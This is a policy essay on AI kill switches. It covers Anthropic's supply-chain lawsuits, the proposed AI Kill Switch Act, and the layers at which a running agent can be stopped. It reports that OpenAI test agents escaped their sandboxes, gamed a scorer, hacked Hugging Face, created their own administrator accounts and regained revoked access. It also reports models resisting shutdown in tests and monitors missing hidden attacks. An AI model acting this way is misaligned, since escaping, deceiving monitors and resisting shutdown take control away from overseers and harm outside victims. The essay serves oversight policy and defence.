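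These concerns would justify switching to another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but they do not justify making a caterer at an army base stop using Claude to plan its menus.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit. In the five counts of the other complaint, filed in San Francisco, Anthropic accuses the government of retaliating against protected speech and ignoring required procedures (Beck, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026). Dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's competitors, wrote to the court in support of Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

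In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into the Pentagon's systems. Nobody disputed that the company could not view, alter or switch off Claude once it was running there. The government still argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin took this as evidence of retaliation. The government said it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but it had to prove this and could not. It had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without complaint and first raised the supply-chain label after the dispute became public.

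The D.C. Circuit disagreed. In April it declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to think Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, and rejected the free-speech and due process claims, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

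Differences between the cases explain some of the conflict. Lin also reviewed Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, which went well beyond the designation. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the other refers to "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was worried about deceptive acts by "nefarious actors" rather than a contractor openly enforcing its terms. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing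 En Banc* (2026) similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different threat. But the courts also disagreed about whether the government had violated the Constitution, which the wording of the statutes cannot fully explain.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favor of the executive, which is a small sample.

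A supply-chain label is much less drastic than a shutdown. Claude kept running for the public, and the government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to close a business. Judges should therefore be stricter with a politically motivated shutdown order. But a company would have to challenge that order in the D.C. Circuit, and the court's decision in Anthropic's case makes it less likely that judges would read the AI Kill Switch Act's vague loss-of-control clause in light of its graver examples. The majority gave "manipulate" a broad, neutral meaning even though it appeared beside "sabotage" and "maliciously".

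The dispute also suggests that a developer could comply with one department and be seen as a security risk by another. Michael treated the possibility that Anthropic could disable Claude as a reason to distrust the company. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have that ability, and it contains no exception for models the armed forces use.

The evidence that the June 2026 order was politically motivated is weaker. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, as Rozenshtein notes. That looks like selective enforcement, but Amazon had given officials a specific warning about Fable, which gave them a reason to start with Anthropic.

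### Phone and internet shutdowns

Governments have a longer record of shutting down communications. Access Now, a digital-rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Myanmar, under military rule, had 85, and India had 84 despite its elections and independent courts. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, and protests were also frequent. Some governments cut connections to stop students from cheating in exams.

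On 11 August 2011, BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, cut off mobile phone service in its downtown stations for about three hours to prevent protesters from coordinating. They had planned to disrupt the trains that day, after a BART police officer shot and killed Charles Hill on a station platform in July. BART said it was protecting passengers on crowded platforms, but the shutdown also left those passengers unable to call an ambulance from their phones.

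The federal government has a procedure for cutting off mobile service, SOP 303, which dates from 2006. A state's homeland-security adviser or the Department of Homeland Security can ask a national coordinating centre to arrange a shutdown in a tunnel or across a whole city, for instance to stop someone from detonating a bomb by phone. The centre asks a series of questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, but the questions are secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center sued to obtain the procedure, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2015 that the department could withhold it if disclosure might endanger lives. The public does not know whether or how often officials have used SOP 303.

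These cases resemble an AI shutdown in that an official can cite public safety, act within hours and cut off many people who have done nothing wrong. They also show that abuse is not confined to dictatorships. An even closer parallel to the account-suspension clause comes from India. In February 2021, during farmers' protests, its government ordered Twitter to block about 250 accounts, including that of the news magazine *The Caravan*. Twitter restored the accounts within hours, and officials then threatened its staff with prosecution.

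These precedents are better evidence of the danger of orders during protests and elections than of how officials would respond to a runaway agent. An internet shutdown cuts people off from almost everything, whereas people who lose one AI model can usually switch to another. A phone network also does nothing on its own, so officials who shut one down are nearly always trying to stop what people are saying or planning, but an official shutting down an AI agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems may have no interest in what anyone is saying. Access Now's count also doesn't show how often governments had the power to cut off communications and chose not to. BART switched off equipment that it controlled, so a law about orders to private companies would have made no difference.

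In 2013, after the BART shutdown, California enacted section 7908 of its Public Utilities Code, which in most cases requires officials to get a judge's order before they interrupt communications. The judge must find probable cause that someone is using or will use the service unlawfully, that serious and immediate danger will follow without an interruption, and that the interruption is narrowly tailored to protect free speech. Service must resume once the danger has passed. If someone could die or suffer serious injury before a judge can act, officials may interrupt service first, but they must normally apply for an order within six hours.

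### Whether a statute would narrow the power

Rozenshtein, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply-chain case, argued three days after the June order that the US government was already treating advanced models as assets it could switch on and off. If the government is going to do this, he thinks Congress should supply "meaningful standards and a defined process". On this view, defeating a shutdown law would not protect companies from abuse, because officials would keep using export controls or procurement rules that Congress wrote for other purposes.

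Congress had a similar argument in 2010, when Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed letting the president declare a cyber emergency and order the owners of critical networks to take protective measures. Critics called this an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that a 1934 law already let the president close wire communications during a war or the threat of one, and that their bill was narrower. In 2011 they reintroduced it with a clause denying every federal official the authority to shut down the internet, even under the 1934 law. Congress passed neither version, so the broader 1934 power remained in force.

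The AI Kill Switch Act has no clause like the one added in 2011. It does not repeal the export-control power or require officials to use the bill's procedure, so a Secretary who could not prove a covered incident could ask the Commerce Department to send another letter. A company could argue that Congress, by setting conditions for emergency shutdowns, had implicitly ruled out shutdowns that do not meet them. Courts sometimes accept that kind of argument, but Congress could state the rule explicitly, as it did in 1978 when it made the new surveillance law and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance. Rozenshtein's argument would be strong if the bill had an exclusivity clause, but as drafted the bill mostly gives officials an additional power.

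Even a law that Congress intends as a limit on presidential power can fail to limit it. In 1977, Congress passed a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to restrain presidents' use of emergency economic powers. Presidents have since declared more than 70 emergencies under it.

### Outside assessment, second signatures and expiry dates

In an essay published days before the June order, Amodei also wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model that a third-party assessment finds to pose unacceptable risks, and he called for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He has an obvious interest in such protection, but outside assessment would make abuse harder, because an official with a private grudge would need technical findings to act on it. Outside assessment suits decisions about whether to release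 a model better than emergencies, when there may be no time for it. Its value as a safeguard would also depend on who chose the assessors.

Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would decide to order a shutdown and on what grounds. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. An official could use that fear to defend an abusive order as well as a necessary one.

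Requiring two agencies to approve an order would go further than the AI Kill Switch Act, under which the Secretary must consult two other officials but can ignore their advice. A second signature would help if one department had misread the evidence, but it would do little against a president with a grudge, because both officials would work for that president. After Trump's post about Anthropic, the Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others began dropping its products within days, and Lin's account of the record contains no sign that any of them had first determined for itself that Claude was dangerous.

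An inspector general, who audits a federal department from within, could review each shutdown order and report whether the evidence supported it. Inspectors can see classified material and interview staff, so they may discover a motive that a company could not prove. But they usually report after the damage is done, and presidents can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on one night in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

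Expiry dates on shutdown orders would reduce the government's leverage, since a company would not have to make concessions to get an indefinite order lifted. They work poorly if the official who issued the order can renew it. National emergencies lapse each year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 every year since. An expiry date would restrain a determined administration only if a judge or Congress had to approve renewals.

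California's rule for phone shutdowns is the best model among these safeguards, because it involves a judge, whom the executive cannot dismiss. Six hours may be too short to assemble evidence about a model's behaviour, but a day or two would probably be enough for a judge to reject an obvious pretext. The judge could also ask why officials had spared a competitor's model with the same abilities. But no judge would see an informal request to suspend an account. To expose that kind of pressure, Congress could require the department to record every account or use pattern it identifies to a company, give the list to an inspector general, and notify the users once that would no longer compromise an investigation.

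## Whether hosted models and running agents can be shut down

A fair procedure for ordering a shutdown helps only if someone can carry out the order. Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order within hours, but officials had told it which two models they meant, and it knew where both were running. People dealing with an agent that acts on its own may have neither advantage. A reliable shutdown has to pass four tests:

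1. Somebody notices the problem.
2. They find the system that is causing it.
3. They stop it before it does most of the harm.
4. They can verify that it has stopped.

A shutdown fails if any one step fails. If each step worked nine times in ten and failures were independent, the shutdown would work only about two times in three. The AI Kill Switch Act deals mainly with the third step. The four capabilities it requires are all ways to stop a model or cut off access to it, and a company can report a covered incident only after noticing it.

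### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, on a very hard set of problems called ExploitGym. They reached the internet and one another, which OpenAI had not intended, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

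OpenAI had its first warning weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and an alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to them.

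OpenAI could have ended the run in June with ordinary tools. Its staff knew that something odd was happening but misjudged how serious it was. A legal duty to be able to shut agents down would probably have changed little at that point. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Connecting the attack to its source took even longer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, removed the attacker from its systems and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare stolen credentials until 20 July, when they realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. Even with the AI Kill Switch Act in force, the Secretary of Homeland Security could have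 read about the attack on 16 July without knowing which company to send an order to.

Several companies could have interrupted some of the agents' activity. Hugging Face revoked credentials and rebuilt its machines. A customer of Modal, a cloud company, could have switched off an application it was running that the agents used as a launchpad. But only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and for a week after the break-in it did not know they were responsible.

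Stopping the agents still took OpenAI time after it received its alert. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows agents taking over part of the test environment at 16:50, nearly five hours later. The company began stopping ExploitGym runs that day and blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything involving that family of research models. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model, from the same family. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from this checkpoint. The company owned the models and controlled the environment they ran in, but its list of what was running was incomplete for six days.

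The agents lacked many of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. When the company later tested the models with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, their tendency to attack infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold. The incident is therefore weak evidence about ordinary customers' agents, but much better evidence about powerful models under test, when developers deliberately remove safeguards to see what a model can do.

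### Noticing sooner

OpenAI now relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of incident, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the breach.

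Staff would also need to respond to alerts faster. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the whole process could take an hour. On 11 July, agents took only 29 minutes to go from uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face to sharing the company's credentials on their message board. An hour would have been too long at that stage, but a warning the day before would have left plenty of time.

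OpenAI wants to shut down models without human involvement in the most urgent cases. In September it told two members of Congress that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). An automatic system could act in seconds, but it would also act on false alarms. Mistaken shutdowns are tolerable for an experiment, but much less so for a model that a hospital is using.

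Even active monitoring has limits. Anthropic tested its monitor for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight of the 40 every time. Anthropic had designed these attacks to be hard to spot, so the figures do not show how often the monitor would miss less subtle ones. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reports that Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. In those cases, a contractor had mistakenly left the models with internet access.

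Reading a model's reasoning is useful only while it is legible and honest. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive in September about reports that changes to GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, had made it "even less auditable and more prone to deception". This is an allegation, not a measurement. Models have also interfered with shutdown in controlled tests. Palisade Research found in September 2025 that several leading models sometimes did so even when instructed not to.

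TJ Marlin, who runs a company that sells AI security software, told Computer Weekly that detection is "the real bottleneck" because nobody can shut down what they haven't detected (*US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*). He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the July incident supports his claim.

### Eight levels at which to act

Once people have found the system, they have to choose where to stop it. The layers that Feldgoise and colleagues describe can be divided into eight. The times below are rough estimates that assume the owner is willing to act and knows exactly what to stop.

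| Level | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What else it stops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Account | The developer or cloud company that sells access | Seconds to minutes | The customer's other work on the account |
| Credentials | Whoever issued the password or key, often an outside company | Minutes, for credentials they know about | Any honest program using the same credentials |
| Software | The developer, for the model; the customer, for the agent | Minutes to hours | Every user of the model or feature |
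| Cloud | The cloud company | Minutes to hours | Whatever else the customer runs there |
| Chip | The data centre; under some proposals, a licensing body | Minutes by hand; days or weeks if a licence has to expire | Other models and customers sharing the chip |
| Data centre | The building's operator | Minutes to hours | Every tenant in the building |
| Network | The operator and its internet providers | Minutes for one address; hours or longer for every route | All the site's outside connections |
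| Power | The operator on site; the utility outside | Seconds on site; possibly days from outside | The whole site, and perhaps its neighbours' supply |

Suspending an account is usually the best first step, because it affects one customer and is easy to reverse. It fails if the agent has other accounts. When OpenAI cleaned up on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created for themselves. Revoking credentials can also fail. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents had regained administrator access by 13 July.

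Stopping the model itself is broader and more dependable. An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that turns the model's answers into actions, and the program can do little without new answers. But any job the program has already started on another computer may keep running. Marlin points out that stopping the model also doesn't undo earlier actions. If an agent has left itself a way back into a company's network, someone still has to find and close it.

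The four capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act operate at the account and software levels, and the bill puts no duty on the owners of the lower levels. That is sensible for most incidents, where suspending an account is enough, but it leaves officials without a prepared alternative if the developer cannot stop the model.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for commercial hacking work, and runs it in a data centre where it rents space. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities while sending the firm false logs. The firm sees nothing wrong, and the developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives it no control over the agent or its hardware. If the firm also fell below the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue threshold, an order could go only to the developer and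 would achieve little.

### One model, four sellers

Suppose a developer sells a model on its own website and through three cloud companies, A, B and C. One of B's customers uses the model to run an agent, and hosts the agent's surrounding program on a server rented from a fifth company. On a Saturday night, a water company sees a stranger logging in to its pump controls.

The water company can revoke the stolen login within minutes, which ends this intrusion unless the agent has stolen others. The company knows only one thing about the attacker, the address of the rented server, but the server's owner can identify the tenant and disconnect the machine, which stops the agent's program. If the tenant cooperates, its records will show that the agent was using the model through B, and B can suspend the account. These few companies can stop the agent without switching off the model, although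 suspending the account also interrupts the customer's other work.

Now suppose that agents belonging to unrelated customers begin doing the same thing through all four sellers. The fault is probably in the model, so the developer decides to withdraw it. The developer can stop its own service directly, but it may need the cloud companies to stop theirs, because they don't necessarily give developers access to the systems where the models run. Amazon, for instance, tells customers of its Bedrock service that model developers have no access to the accounts that host the models. If A and B act within an hour but C's on-call manager waits until Monday for a lawyer's approval, agents using C can keep running on the model for the rest of the weekend.

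The June withdrawal shows that sellers can act together quickly, but a government order might not apply to all of them. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a cloud company that offers the model to others only if the company met the revenue floor. If it did not, officials would have to rely on the developer's contract with the company, which might not let the developer demand an immediate stop.

Verifying the shutdown would require evidence from all of them. Each seller could report how many requests its copies of the model were still answering, and the developer could check that its own staff had stopped using it. The water company could watch for new logins, but a night without any would be weak evidence, because an agent might be waiting for its next instruction. Someone would also have to ask whether any customer had a private copy, like the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example.

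### Chips that need a licence

A chip-level control could work even if the developer, the seller and the customer all refused to act. Researchers proposed the idea in early 2024, partly because so few companies make advanced AI chips. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* names Nvidia, AMD and Intel. The think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) each suggested licences that a chip's owner would have to keep renewing. Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024), which criticises these proposals, compares RAND's "offline licensing" with CNAS's "operating licenses".

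The basic scheme would work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a small secure processor that can check digital signatures.
2. A licensing body, which might be the manufacturer or a government agency, signs a licence for that particular chip. The licence covers a fixed period or a fixed amount of computing.
3. The data centre loads the licence, and the secure processor checks the signature before letting the chip run at full speed.
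4. The secure processor counts down the time or computing that remains, and the data centre applies for a new licence before it runs out.
5. If the licensing body refuses, the chip slows down or stops when the old licence expires.

How fast this works depends on how long licences last. With 30-day licences and renewals spread evenly through the month, the average chip would keep running for 15 days after officials decided to stop it. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that each chip should need a message from the authorities every minute to keep operating. That would be fast enough to stop a running agent, but a one-minute fault in the message system could shut down every data centre that depended on it. A licence lasting about a day might be a reasonable compromise for some uses, though a day is a long time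 during a cyberattack.

A licence also applies to a chip rather than a model, and cloud companies move work between machines all the time. If officials withheld licences for the 1,000 chips running a dangerous model, its operator could move it to another 1,000. Other customers sharing the first group would then lose their computing without the model being stopped. Officials would have to withhold licences for all the operator's chips or get a reliable record of which model each chip was running. Licensing therefore looks more useful against a data centre whose owner persistently defies the law than against one agent on a busy cloud.

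The technology was not ready for either job in 2026. Axios reports that versions already exist, but that CNAS says engineers would need to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass the controls. Chipmakers would also have to agree to build it, or governments would have to force them to. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any.

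Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger obstacle. A software update might add a form of licensing to some of them, but owners could refuse it. If a law required licensing hardware in every new chip from January 2028, the world's AI computing capacity doubled each year, and nobody retired an old chip, unlicensed chips would still supply half of all capacity at the end of 2028 and an eighth at the end of 2030. There would be as many of them as when the law took effect, and they could run a dangerous model for years, because running a model takes far less computing than training it, as Colgan and colleagues note. CNAS also thinks that countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, since buyers could otherwise choose chips without it.

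### Disconnecting a building

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", because somebody can unplug a cable. This is true if the person with access to the cable is willing to unplug it. An operator can usually cut the power to a row of machines, including the backup supply, in less time than lawyers would need to draft a shutdown order.

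Shutting down an AI system is much harder from outside the company that runs it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the US government decided it had to cut the electricity to an AI system, neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

Disconnecting a large data centre from the network is also difficult because it usually has connections to several internet providers, and officials would have to reach each of them. One missed route would leave the agent online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for compelling these companies as ill-suited, untested or both. Cutting the network also leaves the machines running and may lock out the engineers who manage them remotely, which could make it harder to verify that the agent has stopped.

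Data centres spend heavily to keep running through a power cut, so cutting off their electricity is a less certain way to shut them down than it seems. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes until diesel generators start, and the fuel on site commonly lasts a day or more. Da Costa reports in *What Happens To The Power Grid If Thousands of AI Data Centers* that 60 data centres in Northern Virginia, drawing 1,500 megawatts, dropped off the grid at the same moment in July 2024. In a later event outside Washington, data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power in about 30 seconds after a line went down, as ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* reports, and lights flickered as far away as Chicago.

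Both occasions show what might happen if a utility tried to stop an AI model, though nobody was trying to do so on either. The computers could keep running on generators while the sudden loss of demand disturbed everyone else's electricity. An order to disconnect the computers from the grid would therefore have to cover the generators too, and someone would have to go to the site to check.

This assumes that the agent stays in one place. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent could move to other computers faster than officials could detect it and issue an order, they think cutting the power would be unlikely to work. Even for an agent that stays put, they consider cutting grid power a weak fallback.

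### Factory stops, software products and rehearsals

Industry has decades of experience with emergency shutdown. The safety system at a chemical plant generally has sensors that measure a condition such as pressure, a controller that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a valve or switch that brings the process to a safe state. Engineers keep this equipment separate from the controls that run the plant each day, so one fault is less likely to disable both. The international standard for process plants grades safety systems on four levels by how often they fail when needed. A system at the second level may fail at most once in every 100 times it is needed.

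AI developers could copy the separation, the regular testing and the numerical target, but the sensor would be harder to copy. Pressure can be measured and has a known danger point, whereas the staff who looked at OpenAI's agents on 27 June had to interpret ambiguous behaviour. A monitor that reliably caught eight attacks out of 40 would fall far short of the industrial standard. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a capable agent, unlike steam, might well try to evade its monitor.

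Companies can easily neglect a shutdown mechanism that they almost never use. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, the device that should have sealed the well failed. The US Chemical Safety Board later found faulty wiring and failed batteries in its controls, which nobody had noticed before the disaster. A duty to have a shutdown capability would therefore offer limited assurance without realistic tests.

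Software companies have started to sell emergency stops for agents. Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a company's whole account, according to Axios. It works by blocking the credentials that the agent needs, and MuleSoft claims the switch works "even if the agent tries to evade it". The approach is sensible for a company's own agents if all their access goes through the product, but it cannot block a credential it doesn't know about. Some customers may be able to negotiate similar powers, and TechTarget advises companies' technology chiefs to consider the ability to stop AI systems when they sign contracts with vendors.

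Rehearsals so far have focused more on decisions than on equipment. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Hugging Face faced the same problem in a real attack nine months later. Tabletop exercises cannot show whether a cloud company's staff would answer the phone at night or whether every copy of a model would stop. The June 2026 order was closer to a full-scale drill, but it was an easy one to carry out.

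Vermeer also doubts that companies would use a shutdown switch if they had one. Shutting down a model costs its owner money and may help competitors, so managers have a reason to wait for better evidence. OpenAI's rule that responders must pause unless they can show that an alert is false addresses this well by making stopping the default. The rule works best if responders can apply it without asking anyone responsible for the product's revenue.

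### If an agent had spread around the world

The options get much worse if a dangerous system is running on computers in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures the United States might try alone and at short notice against an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of government.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, the targeted computers might survive, since a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse roughly tenfold. The attack could also cripple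 the power grid that people needed for their defence, and other nuclear states could mistake it for the start of a war.

Another option is to shut down the internet worldwide, by interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses or by physically disconnecting important equipment. This might stop copies of the AI from spreading and coordinating. But the internet has many alternative routes and no single owner, so some connections would probably survive, and copies already running could continue offline. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose much of what they depend on, and the people organizing the response would lose their usual means of communication.

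The remaining option is to release other AI systems to hunt the rogue one or compete with it for computing power. This would do less collateral damage if it worked, but Vermeer considers it speculative, and the released systems might also escape control. He concludes that no existing tool is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread globally, and that governments should focus on preventing such a spread and planning for it together. He told Hall that local intervention could be enough for the incidents that have happened so far.

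## Whether a shutdown mechanism creates a new security weakness

Critics think a compulsory off switch would give attackers a new way to cause disruption. An attacker who can switch off an AI model can disrupt every system that depends on it without breaking into any of them. Whoever operates the switch needs privileged access to the developer's systems, which hackers look for because it lets them do a lot of damage at once. Staff could also trigger the switch by mistake. If banks, hospitals and water companies come to rely on a few models, an unnecessary shutdown could itself be a disaster.

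Two opinion articles from 2026 make this argument in the most detail. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls a kill switch a backdoor, meaning "a deliberately engineered vulnerability". It predicts that the people defending the backdoor would lose to attackers more often than not, and asks why Congress would build such a weakness into agents that are starting to run banking, power and water systems. It argues instead for mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules.

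*An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) opens with an imagined AI that disables air traffic control while planes are in the air and changes its server passwords to lock out its operators. The writers, who describe themselves as lawyers and technologists, think a kill switch would not solve that problem and would endanger critical infrastructure. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, lists the article as the work of an affiliate.

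The scenario in the Washington Examiner is mostly an argument for a better switch. A switch that relied on the stolen passwords would be useless, but one with separate accounts and equipment might still work. The prediction in CyberScoop is a more direct challenge, and the main evidence for it is a failed government project from the 1990s.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, designed by the National Security Agency to encrypt phone calls and data but let investigators listen in. The two chips on a call encrypted it with a temporary key. The sender's chip also transmitted a 128-bit block containing a copy of that key, encrypted with a second key unique to the chip. Two federal agencies would each hold half of the second key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call. The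 receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a valid block, to prevent users from leaving it out.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how a user could send a fake block that the receiving chip would accept but that would give an investigator nonsense instead of the key. The receiving chip could check the block only with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass. A user could test random blocks on their own chip until one passed, then send that one. If each test took 38 milliseconds, about as long as one encryption operation on Blaze's test card, the search would last around 40 minutes, which is too slow for most phone calls but fine for email.

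The flaw let users escape the government's access but did not let outsiders listen to anyone, so CyberScoop is mistaken that it let unauthorized parties exploit the backdoor. The closest AI equivalent would be an operator or a model disabling a shutdown mechanism while making it appear to work.

Critics of Clipper in 1993 also worried that someone would steal the government's keys, and Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that they asked how officials would secure the key database. The question was never settled, because only AT&T made a full product with the system and the government later abandoned it.

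The CyberScoop author acknowledges that the analogy is also limited because Clipper put the confidentiality of messages at risk, whereas a shutdown mechanism threatens the availability of a service. Nobody can make a stolen message secret again, and the victim may never learn of the theft. A company whose model is shut down will notice quickly and can switch it back on, though that may be too late for a hospital that needed the model while it was off.

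### Wiretaps that phone companies operate

Telephone wiretaps are a better precedent for the critics. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American phone companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The companies operate the equipment and the government holds no key, which is also how the AI Kill Switch Act would work.

In 2024, US officials disclosed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, had broken into several phone companies' networks. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in November that the hackers had copied some information about court-ordered surveillance requests. In a worse case in Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's, using wiretap functions that were built into Vodafone's network but that the company was not using.

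These cases show that a switch can be unsafe even when a company holds it. But they are weaker evidence about AI shutdown than they seem. Officials have not identified the American wiretap equipment as the hackers' way in, and hackers inside a phone network can do great harm without it. The law also required phone companies to have a dangerous ability they would not otherwise have needed, since they have little business reason to copy customers' calls secretly.

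An AI developer already needs to be able to stop its models so that it can replace old versions, move work between machines and suspend customers who don't pay. Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos in June, although no law required it to maintain the ability to do so. A hacker with administrator access at a developer could already cause an outage, as OpenAI's own agents did in one internal service in July.

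Requiring companies to be able to shut down their models would add risk mainly if it changed how they do so. At present, withdrawing a model completely may require several teams and several cloud companies to act. That is slow, but an attacker would have to fool or compromise all of them. A single command that stops every copy would save hours in an emergency but give an attacker one target. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require a single command, but the heavy fines for defying an order would encourage companies to build one.

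Such a command can also go wrong without an attacker. In October 2021, a Facebook engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command that disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours.

### Forged orders and false alarms

The bill would create a new security weakness, because developers' staff would expect emergency orders from the Department of Homeland Security and an attacker could send a fake one. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customers' addresses and phone numbers to hackers who posed as police officers and sent fake emergency requests, sometimes from hacked police email accounts, Bloomberg reported in 2022. A company that feared a large fine might stop its model before checking whether the order was real.

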